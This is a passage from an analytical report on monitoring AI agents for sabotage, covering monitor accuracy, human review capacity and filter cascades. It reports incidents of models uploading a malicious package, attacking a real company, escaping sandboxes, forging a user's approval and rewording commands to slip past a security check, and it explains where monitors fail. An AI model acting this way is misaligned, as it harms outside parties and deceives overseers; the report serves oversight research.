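which can never exceed δ/√ρ, however long the session is. For a shift of 0.2 in every step and a 1% false alarm rate:

| Correlation between steps | Separation after 100 steps | Caught after 100 steps | Caught in an endless session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 37% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 18% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 7% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 4% | 5% |

A correlation of 0.1 between steps would be hard to see on a graph, but it makes 100 steps equivalent to about nine independent ones. The 37% figure for 100 faint steps is therefore close to a best case.

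Correlation between false alarms, by contrast, reduces the number of sessions flagged by mistake. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the running example produces about 2,000 false alarms a week. If these are independent, they are spread over about 1,810 sessions. If they come in bursts of ten because the same odd task keeps setting off the monitor, staff have only about 200 sessions to open.

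An agent's steps also depend on each other. Anthropic replayed parts of one incident and inserted a reminder that the agent should touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Sessions that start to go wrong apparently tend to stay wrong, so harmful steps are likely to come in long runs.

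### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

The four incidents happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and it had access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed the package. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's.

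Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to search them to save time, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August 2026 while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

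A lower threshold wouldn't have prevented this miss, because the search never reached the transcript. The two-curve model leaves out this kind of failure. A monitor that catches 95% of attacks in the sessions it sees, but sees only 80% of sessions, has a real catch rate of 76%, and its scores won't show the difference.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts). A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

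The first scan removed 98% of the transcripts but still left 2.3 million for every incident. At 20 minutes each, reading all the remaining transcripts would have taken people about 3 million hours, so the second stage had to be automated too. For a single monitor to leave people only 100 honest transcripts, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 4.8 million. Catching 90% of incidents at that rate would require a separation of 6.3, far above the 4 that represents blatant attacks. This was a one-off investigation rather than routine monitoring, but it shows how accurate a monitor must be when incidents are this rare.

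The search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but less than one might expect from the number of transcripts. Finding all four known incidents again is only weak evidence of a high catch rate, because a search that caught half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The four were similar to one another, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. A scan for internet access would also miss a backdoor that an agent wrote into the company's own code without going online.

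Anthropic's assessment of the four incidents didn't cover a similar one from July. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the model.

### What step-by-step monitors made of the incidents

Anthropic also ran several of its monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely. The table shows how many of the model's actions two of these monitors flagged.

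| Incident | Auto mode | Offline monitor, which reads sessions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | 66% | about 1% |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | 55% | about 50% during the attack |
| An internal research model breaks into an outside system | 7% | flagged the incident, but only because the model remarked on the harm |

If denials were independent and the agent kept going after each one, auto mode would deny three actions in a row after about 7 actions at the 66% rate, 11 at the 55% rate, and 3,100 at the 7% rate. A rule that rarely interrupts honest work can therefore also take a very long time to interrupt an attack. Anthropic suggests that the 7% rate was so low because the third session looked like an ordinary security exercise, which auto mode was instructed not to block.

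Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers were much more sensitive. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each session, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. All of them flagged the instructions, before the model had done anything, because these described a hacking exercise. The classifiers would have stopped the incidents, but also every legitimate exercise of that kind. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much.

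The offline monitor's 1% is the clearest example of errors that are not independent. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. It could have caught the problem at any of some 1,900 actions, but it kept repeating the same mistake, so the length of the record helped little.

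Even so, flagging 1% of 1,900 actions produces about 19 flags. Whether that is suspicious depends on how many flags an honest session of the same length would produce. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, an honest session would average about two, so 19 would be overwhelming evidence that something was unusual. At a rate of 1%, an honest session would also average about 19, so the count would be ordinary. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

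The same incident shows that a longer record can mislead. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the session in isolation, and they judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the session, the model's reasoning included a clear statement to that effect for only about 1% of its actions. The copies were not acting as monitors, but a monitor that reads the whole trajectory also reads the agent's account of its actions and may be misled by it. A company could reasonably score the trajectory both with and without the agent's reasoning, since Baker and colleagues found that the reasoning can help a monitor considerably when the model is candid.

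### When honest agents overreach

Agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, even when they aren't trying to sabotage anything. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, occasionally got around restrictions during work inside the company. In one case, a deletion needed the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. In another, a faulty security check was blocking the model's commands, and the model rewrote a command so that the check wouldn't recognise it. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

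These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). Over a session of 200 responses, a rate of 0.01% would give a 2% chance of at least one such case. In the running example, that would be about 200 overreaching sessions a week, compared with ten sabotaged ones. The true number would probably be smaller, because 0.01% is an upper limit and such behaviour tends to cluster.

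A monitor can give overreach as high a suspicion score as blatant sabotage, because the agent is openly getting around a restriction. Overreach therefore raises the threshold more than the unusual honest code described earlier. If 2% of honest sessions involve overreach and have an average score of 4, the company has to raise its threshold from 2.3 to 4.0 to keep false alarms at 1%. The share of blatant attacks it catches then falls from 95% to 50%, and the share of sneaky ones falls from 37% to 2%.

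Models also differ in how much they overreach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Rates in ordinary work would be far lower, since most ordinary tasks have a permitted solution. But a threshold based on one model's honest work could be badly wrong for another.

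It is debatable whether a flag on such a session is a false alarm. The agent wasn't plotting, so under the definition of sabotage the flag is false. But a manager would certainly want to know that an agent had invented a user's approval. The four incidents are similarly hard to classify. Claude never tried to hide what it was doing, so a strict count would treat an attack on a real company as an honest session.

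Developers can also change their minds about the same transcripts. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. After a longer study, Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned, concluding that they had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way.

A monitor's measured precision can change severalfold depending on whether overreach counts as a catch. Suppose auditors open 100 flagged sessions and find sabotage in 4, overreach in 20 and nothing wrong in 76. Precision is 4% if only sabotage counts and 24% if overreach counts too. A company that records the 20 as false alarms may tune its monitor to ignore behaviour it would want to stop. If it records them as catches, it may think the monitor is good at finding sabotage when it is mostly finding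 agents that made no attempt to hide. Counting overreach separately avoids both mistakes, although auditors will still disagree about which sessions are overreach.

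## How much human review is affordable, and how well do people do it?

Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that staff at each company review a few dozen flagged AI sessions a week. The monitors raise far more flags than that, so other models largely determine which cases a person sees. People also tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists have shown this repeatedly with images, but it is much less clear how far it applies to reading code.

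### Ten thousand flags, twenty transcripts

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company monitored its employees' use of Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.5 looked for misaligned actions and raised about 10,000 flags a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removed common kinds of false alarm, and a tool built on the same model summarised the remaining transcripts. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

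At 20 minutes each, reading 20 transcripts takes just under seven hours. Reading one transcript for each of the 10,000 flags would take about 3,300 hours a week, the full-time work of 83 people. The real figure would probably be lower, because one session can raise several flags.

The number of trajectories read in full later rose to about 50 a week, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's next report. At the same speed, reading them would take 17 hours a week.

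OpenAI's review volume was similar. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or 46 a week, raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff for review. That is at most about one trajectory in 10,000. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, and no conversation raised an alert of the highest severity.

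Both volumes are smaller than the 100 audits a week in the running example. If that company could read only as much as Anthropic's researchers do, its catch rates would be:

| Audits a week | Blatant | Sneaky | Near-indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 18% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 91% | 28% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 95% | 37% | 3% |

Increasing audits from 20 to 50 takes ten more hours and catches about one more sneaky backdoor a week, but it catches almost no additional near-indistinguishable attacks.

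Human review probably has limits besides money. Anthropic gives this work to researchers who specialise in controlling untrusted models, and they are scarce. They also have other work, and their review has found very little. By February, neither the monitor nor Anthropic's employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage the company was looking for.

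### The February recall tests

Anthropic tested the first monitor on four sets of transcripts containing harmful actions. The table adds a 95% confidence interval to each result, which is roughly the range of true catch rates compatible with that result.

| Test set | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks | 91% of 187 | 86% to 95% |
| Simple attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute | 37 of 37 | 91% to 100% |
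| Attacks supplied by researchers linked to Apollo Research | 98% of 46 | 88% to 99.9% |
| Real transcripts edited by hand | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |

The intervals use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method. When a monitor catches all n cases, the lower end is the catch rate p that would give it a 2.5% chance of doing so. Solving pⁿ = 0.025 gives p = 0.025^(1/n), which is 0.91 for 37 cases and 0.48 for five. A monitor that missed half of all such attacks would still catch five out of five about 3% of the time.

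The five edited transcripts are the closest to real work, but they are too few to show much. Ruling out a miss rate above 10% would require the monitor to catch 36 out of 36 such transcripts. Anthropic also chose sessions that offered good opportunities for harm, and didn't repeatedly revise the edits to get them past a monitor.

The interval for the 187 synthetic transcripts assumes that each is an independent test, which may not be true if many are variations on a few scenarios. If there were 20 scenarios, and results within the same scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the 187 transcripts would be equivalent to only about 53 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 79% and 97%.

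Even the wider interval accounts only for random variation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the tool results in the synthetic set and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the simple attacks, and both are much older than the models Anthropic was using in February. More cases of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the monitor performs against attacks by a stronger model.

Anthropic reported these catch rates without a matching false alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how subtle the "subtle" attacks were. In the two-curve model, catching 91% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate requires a separation of 3.7, which would make the attacks nearly blatant. At a 20% false alarm rate, a separation of 2.2 would be enough.

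### Why the catch rate of the whole chain is unknown

A flag prevents nothing unless somebody eventually acts on it. For a harmful session to come to light through this system, every stage has to work:

catch rate of the chain = P(monitor flags it) × P(filter keeps it, if flagged) × P(person opens it, if kept) × P(person recognises it, if opened).

Anthropic tested the first monitor but not the filter. The monitor caught about 91% of the synthetic attacks, so the whole chain can catch at most that share of similar attacks. The tests don't show how much lower the chain's rate could be. The table combines the measured 91% with three sets of invented rates for the later stages.

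| Stage | Favourable | Middling | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Filter keeps it | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Person opens it | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Person recognises it | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Whole chain | 70% | 25% | 2% |

In the middle case, a perfect first monitor would raise the chain's catch rate only from 25% to 28%. A company that tests only the first monitor may spend its effort on the stage where improvement would help least.

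The researcher's chance of opening the right transcript depends heavily on the summaries. If 1,000 transcripts were left after filtering and the researcher picked 20 at random, each would have a 2% chance of being opened. For the right transcript, that could rise to nearly 100% if the summary mentions the harmful step, or fall to almost nothing if it doesn't.

Multiplying rates from separate tests would also be unreliable. An attack that the first monitor flags is probably more obvious than average, so the filter might keep a larger share of flagged attacks than of attacks in general. But the filter is meant to discard things that look like common false alarms, and a subtle attack may look exactly like one. To measure the overall detection rate, the company would have to feed in test attacks at the start and count how many a researcher identifies at the end.

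Anthropic also did not evaluate how well the last stage, its follow-up investigations, catches misaligned behaviour. It expects these investigations to catch blatant cases, but warns that they may not reliably catch subtler ones "where there isn't a smoking gun." Its later adversarial testing covered only one key component of the monitoring system, according to an April correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

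OpenAI has come closer to testing a whole chain. It replayed records of the attack on Hugging Face through its improved system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox. According to NDTV Profit, that was more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. In a live training run in September, the system flagged a model's unexpected internet access within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later.

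Both results are encouraging, but a chain that caught only half of such incidents would still have a one-in-four chance of catching both. The September case may also be public only because the system caught it, so it isn't a random trial. And both incidents involved agents breaking out of their environment, which probably leaves clearer traces than a backdoor in code.

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, according to IT Brief UK. This is another useful check because the employees' reports didn't depend on the monitor. But people report what strikes them as odd, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitor catches sabotage that looks ordinary.

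### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the models it watches. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson as saying that the figure reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers.

Computing is expensive, but a company can buy more of it as its agents do more work. It can't add skilled reviewers as quickly, particularly if they have to respond immediately.

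OpenAI's August rules, described earlier, allowed 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 to clear the most serious alerts before staff paused the work. A problem could therefore continue for about an hour after detection even if everyone met the limits. By October, according to NDTV Profit, high-priority security alerts typically reached staff within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts could pause the work automatically.

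The second limit favours caution when the evidence is unclear. Under OpenAI's rule, work stops unless staff can show that the alarm is false, whereas an unsure reviewer in an ordinary audit queue can let the code through.

The cost is that false alarms also stop work when they arrive too close together. Suppose one person is on duty, every alert is false, and each takes exactly 20 minutes to clear. To meet the 30-minute limit, the person has to start on an alert within 10 minutes. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute, and each takes D minutes, the chance of waiting no more than t minutes is

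(1 − λD) × exp(λt), for t less than D.

| Average time between alerts | Share of time spent on alerts | Alerts not cleared in time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 33% | 21% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 53% |

A reviewer who gets an alert every hour is free two-thirds of the time, but a fifth of the alerts would still cause unnecessary pauses. The company could avoid most of these pauses by putting a second reviewer on duty, though that reviewer would be free even more of the time.

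In the running example, reading 100 flagged submissions takes about 33 hours a week if they can wait in a queue. If the company treated each flag as an urgent alert, it would need someone on duty all 168 hours of the week, which takes more than four full-time employees. About 11 of the 100 alerts would still run past the limit. A company can therefore respond this way only to a few serious alerts, and subtle sabotage will often not look serious enough to qualify.

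### Do people miss what they rarely see?

In the running example so far, an auditor who opens a harmful submission always recognises it. The code review experiments described earlier give one reason to doubt that this is realistic, since many developers didn't know what to look for. Research on visual search gives another.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, a simplified version of screening luggage. The researchers varied how often a tool was present:

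| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It also affects experts in their normal work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

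The mammogram experiment is more relevant to AI auditing than the one with pictures of tools, because its participants were trained radiologists. But it covered only one hospital and 50 cancers, and the radiologists may have been more careful in the later session because it was obviously a study.

Auditors in the running example see only flagged submissions, so the prevalence of harmful code in what they review equals the monitor's precision, which is about 4% when attacks are sneaky and 0.3% when they are nearly indistinguishable. If auditors missed 30% of the harmful code they opened, they would find about 2.6 of the 3.7 sneaky backdoors that reach them each week. A better monitor might send auditors more of the sabotage and also help them stay alert, because they would come across it more often.

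Later experiments suggest that when targets are rare, people become less willing to say that a target is there, but no worse at telling targets from other objects (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*). In the two-curve model, the observer's own threshold rises and d stays the same. An increase in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to a rise in that threshold of about one standard deviation.

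This is partly sensible, because someone who counts every error equally should demand more evidence when targets are rare. The same formula sets a monitor's threshold. If the volunteers in the 2005 experiment set their threshold halfway between the two averages when half the pictures contained a tool, their 7% miss rate implies a d of about 3. At 1% prevalence, the threshold with the fewest total errors would then miss about half the tools, so the volunteers were more vigilant than that rule required.

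Misses and false alarms should not count equally in a search for sabotage, because a miss is much worse. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the best threshold at 1% prevalence would be almost the same as when the errors are equally bad and prevalence is 50%, so the volunteers should have kept their miss rate at only 7%. An auditor who has found nothing for months may gradually start treating the two errors as equally bad without deciding to.

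By contrast, Gur, Rockette and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), where 14 readers examined chest X-rays and the share with an abnormality varied from 2% to 28%. However, they measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which stays the same when readers only change their threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal, so the readers could still have missed a larger share of abnormalities at low prevalence.

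Fleck and Mitroff (2007) challenged the original finding more directly in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They argued that volunteers had got used to answering "nothing there" quickly, and often realised their mistake a moment too late. When volunteers could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe then tried harder pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. They reported in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009) that people still often missed some types of rare target when they could correct their answers.

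An auditor who spends 20 minutes on a piece of code has time to reason about it and is unlikely to approve it by pressing the wrong key. But a bored auditor also has more chances to skim during a long review. The experiments on planted security flaws can't show how much the rarity of flaws affects code review, because every participant reviewed flawed code. Rarity seems likely to have some effect, since an auditor who finds a doubtful line still has to decide whether it is suspicious enough to report.

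### Careless approvals and dismissed flags

Approvals that take a few seconds are closer to the laboratory experiments. Claude Code usually asks its user before running a command that the user hasn't already allowed. Anthropic observed that this review seemed weak, probably because almost none of the commands are malicious and users have become less cautious. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically. Anthropic gave no error rate and was guessing at the explanation, but hospitals have had a similar problem, known as alert fatigue.

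Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of these overrides were correct, because the alerts didn't matter for the patient. A high override rate can therefore mean bad alerts, careless clinicians or both.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used records from 112 primary care clinicians to try to separate the causes of alert fatigue (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*). Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept one, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But their response to newly introduced alerts didn't decline over time. Fatigue may therefore come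 more from too many uninformative alerts than from people inevitably wearing out.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' correct flags on training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for too long. A training environment is a set of scored tasks that a model practises on. The flags concerned defects, such as tasks a model could cheat on, rather than sabotage by a model.

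Workload is a more likely explanation for those mistakes than rarity, since problems were common. When Anthropic stopped changes to its environments for about a month in April, it flagged over 10% of those in production and put them back only after fixing them. Problems were therefore at least a hundred times as common as backdoors are in the running example. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, a person had to decide on each flag, and problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Loose criteria may also have contributed, since Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

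Wrongly dismissing a flag can do more damage than missing that one case, because it also makes the monitor look less precise than it is. If auditors review 100 flags, of which 20 are correct, and wrongly dismiss 10 of the correct ones, the company will estimate the monitor's precision at 10% instead of 20%.

### Remedies that have worked

Ranking alerts by severity seems to help people pay attention to them. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about dangerous drug combinations, only one of which displayed alerts differently according to severity. Clinicians at that hospital accepted 29% of moderately serious alerts, compared with 10% at the other. They also accepted 100% of the most serious alerts, compared with 34%, but their system didn't let them override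 those. OpenAI also separates its alerts by severity, although this can't help with sabotage that the monitor rates as minor.

The low-prevalence effect has proved harder to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting volunteers to lower their thresholds, and most failed. They succeeded with a short burst of practice in which targets were common and volunteers got immediate feedback. The volunteers then kept a better threshold through a period when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

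In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had 125 newly trained airport security officers search simulated bags in five blocks. At most 5% of bags contained a threat in the first three blocks. Half did in the fourth, which included feedback, and threats were rare again in the fifth. The officers detected a larger share of the threats in the fourth and fifth blocks than in the first three. Practice with the task may explain part of the improvement, and the experiment doesn't show how long it would last on the job.

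Airports also insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and tell the screener afterwards. An AI company could plant known backdoors in its audit queue, well away from its real software. Suppose the company in the running example replaced ten of its 100 weekly audits with planted cases. Auditors would then see about 3.5 sneaky backdoors a week in the 90 real audits, instead of 3.7. But if the planted cases cut the auditors' miss rate from 30% to 16%, they would find 3.0 sneaky backdoors a week instead of 2.6.

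Those miss rates come from people searching for tools in pictures, so the gain is uncertain. But planted cases would also let the company measure how often its auditors catch sabotage. After ten weeks it would have 100 results, enough to estimate their catch rate on that kind of backdoor to within about nine percentage points. The planted cases would have to be as subtle as the sabotage the company is worried about, or auditors would only get practice at finding obvious sabotage.

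## Can filters, context or random checks lower the cost?

Filters can lower the cost a great deal. In two studies of software security, a second automated stage removed more than 90% of the false alarms, but it discarded 12% to 25% of the real problems that reached it. More context helps only if it contains evidence the monitor lacked. Random checks find very little sabotage, but they work equally well on sabotage that the monitor can't detect.

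### Two monitors in a row

Suppose the company adds a second monitor that reads only what the first one flags, and people read only what both flag. If each monitor catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of honest work, and their errors are independent, the pair catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of backdoors and wrongly flags 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of honest work.

In the week of 10,000 submissions, the first monitor flags nine backdoors and 999 honest submissions, which would take people 336 hours to read. The second monitor narrows these to about eight backdoors and 100 honest submissions, which would take 36 hours. Adding the second monitor saves the company 300 hours of reading a week, but it misses roughly one more backdoor.

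Raising the first monitor's threshold could also have brought the false alarm rate down to 1%. In the two-curve model, that monitor's original rates correspond to a separation of 2.56, so it would catch 59% of backdoors at 1% false alarms. Adding the second monitor instead raises that to 81% because it adds separate evidence.

Now suppose the second monitor catches only 40% of sneaky attacks, still with 10% false alarms. The pair then catches 36%. The company would catch 59% if it switched the second monitor off and raised the first one's threshold. The weak monitor's scores contain some useful information, but when it is used as a filter, any attack it misses is dropped even if the better monitor flagged it. If the company instead added the two scores together, giving more weight to the better monitor, it would catch about 67%, although both monitors would then have to read all 10,000 submissions.

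The order of the monitors affects the cost of the pair but not what it catches. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes the usual practice in medical testing, which is to start with a test that misses few cases and give a more expensive, more specific one only to people who test positive. If one of the company's monitors costs ten times as much per submission as the other, using it second costs about a fifth as much as using it first.

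A filter's precision still depends on the base rate. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which two stages raise precision from 14% to 57% when 5% of items are harmful. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, the same two stages would raise it from 0.3% to 2.5%.

### When both monitors make the same mistakes

Two monitors trained on similar data will probably be fooled by some of the same code. Veterinary researchers have a formula for this overlap because they often combine two imperfect tests for the same disease. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* gives the share of sick animals that test positive on both as the product of the two catch rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the tests tend to miss the same animals. The pair's false alarm rate has the same form.

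For two monitors with 90% catch rates and 10% false alarms, the covariance is 0.09 times the correlation between their errors:

| Correlation between errors | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Honest submissions left to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1% | 100 |
| 0.07 | 82% | 1.6% | 163 |
| 0.56 | 86% | 6% | 603 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 999 |

The catch rate goes up because the second monitor's verdicts become more like the first's, so it discards fewer of the backdoors the first one caught, and also fewer of the false alarms. With the weaker second monitor, the catch rate can rise only from 36% to 40%, while false alarms can still rise from 1% to 10%.

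These averages also depend on real sabotage resembling the attacks the company used for testing. If most sabotage falls in the monitors' shared blind spot, both the 81% and the 36% drop towards zero.

The two middle correlations in the table come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better. Three frontier models from different companies were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Between a frontier model and a small open one, the average correlation was only 0.07. Judging answers isn't the same as looking for sabotage, and the study doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so the table is only an illustration. On a different task, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly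 found that nine models from seven families gave about as much information as two independent votes.

A weak trusted monitor might have an advantage as a partner for a stronger one because it makes different mistakes, but it also makes more of them. The small models in Hossain and colleagues' test were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five of them to six frontier models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that the best three frontier models reached alone.

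Using the same model as both filter and monitor is riskier than using two different models. *Agentic Security* calls two prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency". Anthropic's monitor and filter in February were different models, but both were versions of Claude, so their errors may not have been independent.

Errors in medical tests can also be negatively related. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of a PCR test, which detects a current infection, and an antibody test, which may turn positive only after the infection has cleared. Requiring both to be positive would miss many patients. Similarly, a company shouldn't require flags from both a monitor that specialises in weakened password checks and one that specialises in leaked data. Two monitors work best together in a filter when they flag the same sabotage but wrongly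 flag different honest code.

When the monitors are specialists, it makes more sense to flag anything that either one flags. With independent errors and the original rates, this rule catches 99% of backdoors with 19% false alarms. Shared misses lower the catch rate under this rule, as Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) explain in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*. At a correlation of 0.56, the catch rate falls to 94%.

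*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends this to many checks, any of which can reject a piece of work. If each check catches 70% of errors, five independent checks would miss about 0.2%. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, they miss about 5%, because the errors that pass the early checks are the most likely to pass the later ones. If a tenth of errors pass every check of a given kind, no number of those checks can catch more than 90%. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but the advice to prefer a check that uses different evidence over another of the same kind seems sound.

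### What two real filters lost

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied a filter at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The first stage was a static analysis tool, which searches code for likely bugs without running it. The researchers collected 433 of its warnings, of which 105 were real bugs and 328 were false. Staff spent about ten minutes checking each warning, and a second person spent another ten on any that the first had judged false. The running example's 20 minutes per audit is based on these figures, which come from interviews with five employees. An audit for deliberate sabotage could easily take longer than checking one specific warning.

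The best filter removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings, depending on which AI model it used. It also lost 12% to 25% of the real bugs, or 13 to 26 of the 105. The version using Claude Opus 4 lost the fewest bugs and left about 20 false warnings. At Tencent's reading speeds, it would have cut the manual work from about 127 hours to 22, at a cost of 12 cents a warning.

The study doesn't list the lost bugs separately, but it describes the warnings that every method misjudged, including both real bugs and false alarms. These were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditional statements. The filters were worst at null pointer bugs, where a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing, and best at division by zero, which follows a simpler pattern. Subtle backdoors would probably be mostly among the harder cases, because long functions with many conditions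 offer more places to hide them. Du and colleagues recommend using the filter to replace only one of the two rounds of human review, since it kept less than the 90% of real bugs that companies expect.

The other filter screens skill files, which tell an AI coding agent how to do a particular task. A malicious one might tell the agent to send passwords to a stranger. The filter first searches for 530 suspicious text patterns, and a small AI model then reads the passages around each match. In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on 1,500 honest files and 150 malicious ones.

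| | Malicious files caught | Honest files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 135 of 150 (90.0%) | 406 of 1,500 (27.1%) |
| Patterns, then AI model | about 115 (76.9%) | about 17 (1.13%) |

Fifteen malicious files matched no pattern, so the model never read them. The model cleared about 20 others that the patterns had correctly flagged. Yang and colleagues trace some of the remaining misses to encoded payloads, such as instructions hidden in arithmetic or invisible characters. They also suggest that the selected passages sometimes left out the harmful part. Encoded text in ordinary documentation also caused most of the false alarms, so the filter evidently distinguishes honest files from malicious ones least well when they contain encoded text.

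For each extra malicious file it missed, the second stage removed about 19 false alarms, which Yang and colleagues consider a good trade. The trade looks even better when sabotage is rarer, as in the running example, where the same rates would remove nearly 2,000 false alarms, or 660 hours of reading, for each extra backdoor missed. A company that considers a missed backdoor worse than 2,000 false alarms should still object to the second stage, but it would then need enough staff to read 2,700 flagged submissions a week.

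Neither study shows how a filter would handle sabotage by a capable model. Tencent's bugs were accidental, and SkillGate's malicious files were handmade examples not written to get past this filter.

### More context and more computing

Extra context helps a monitor only if it adds evidence that was missing from the monitor's material. In the Tencent study, Claude Opus 4 with a simple prompt kept 83% of the real bugs but also 74% of the false warnings, which implies a separation of about 0.3. In the best filter, static analysis supplied the conditions under which the program would reach the suspected flaw, and the model could look up the code it needed to check them. The same model then kept 88% of the real bugs and 6% of the false warnings, a separation of 2.7. OpenAI's code reviewer also improved on both measures when it gained access to the whole repository.

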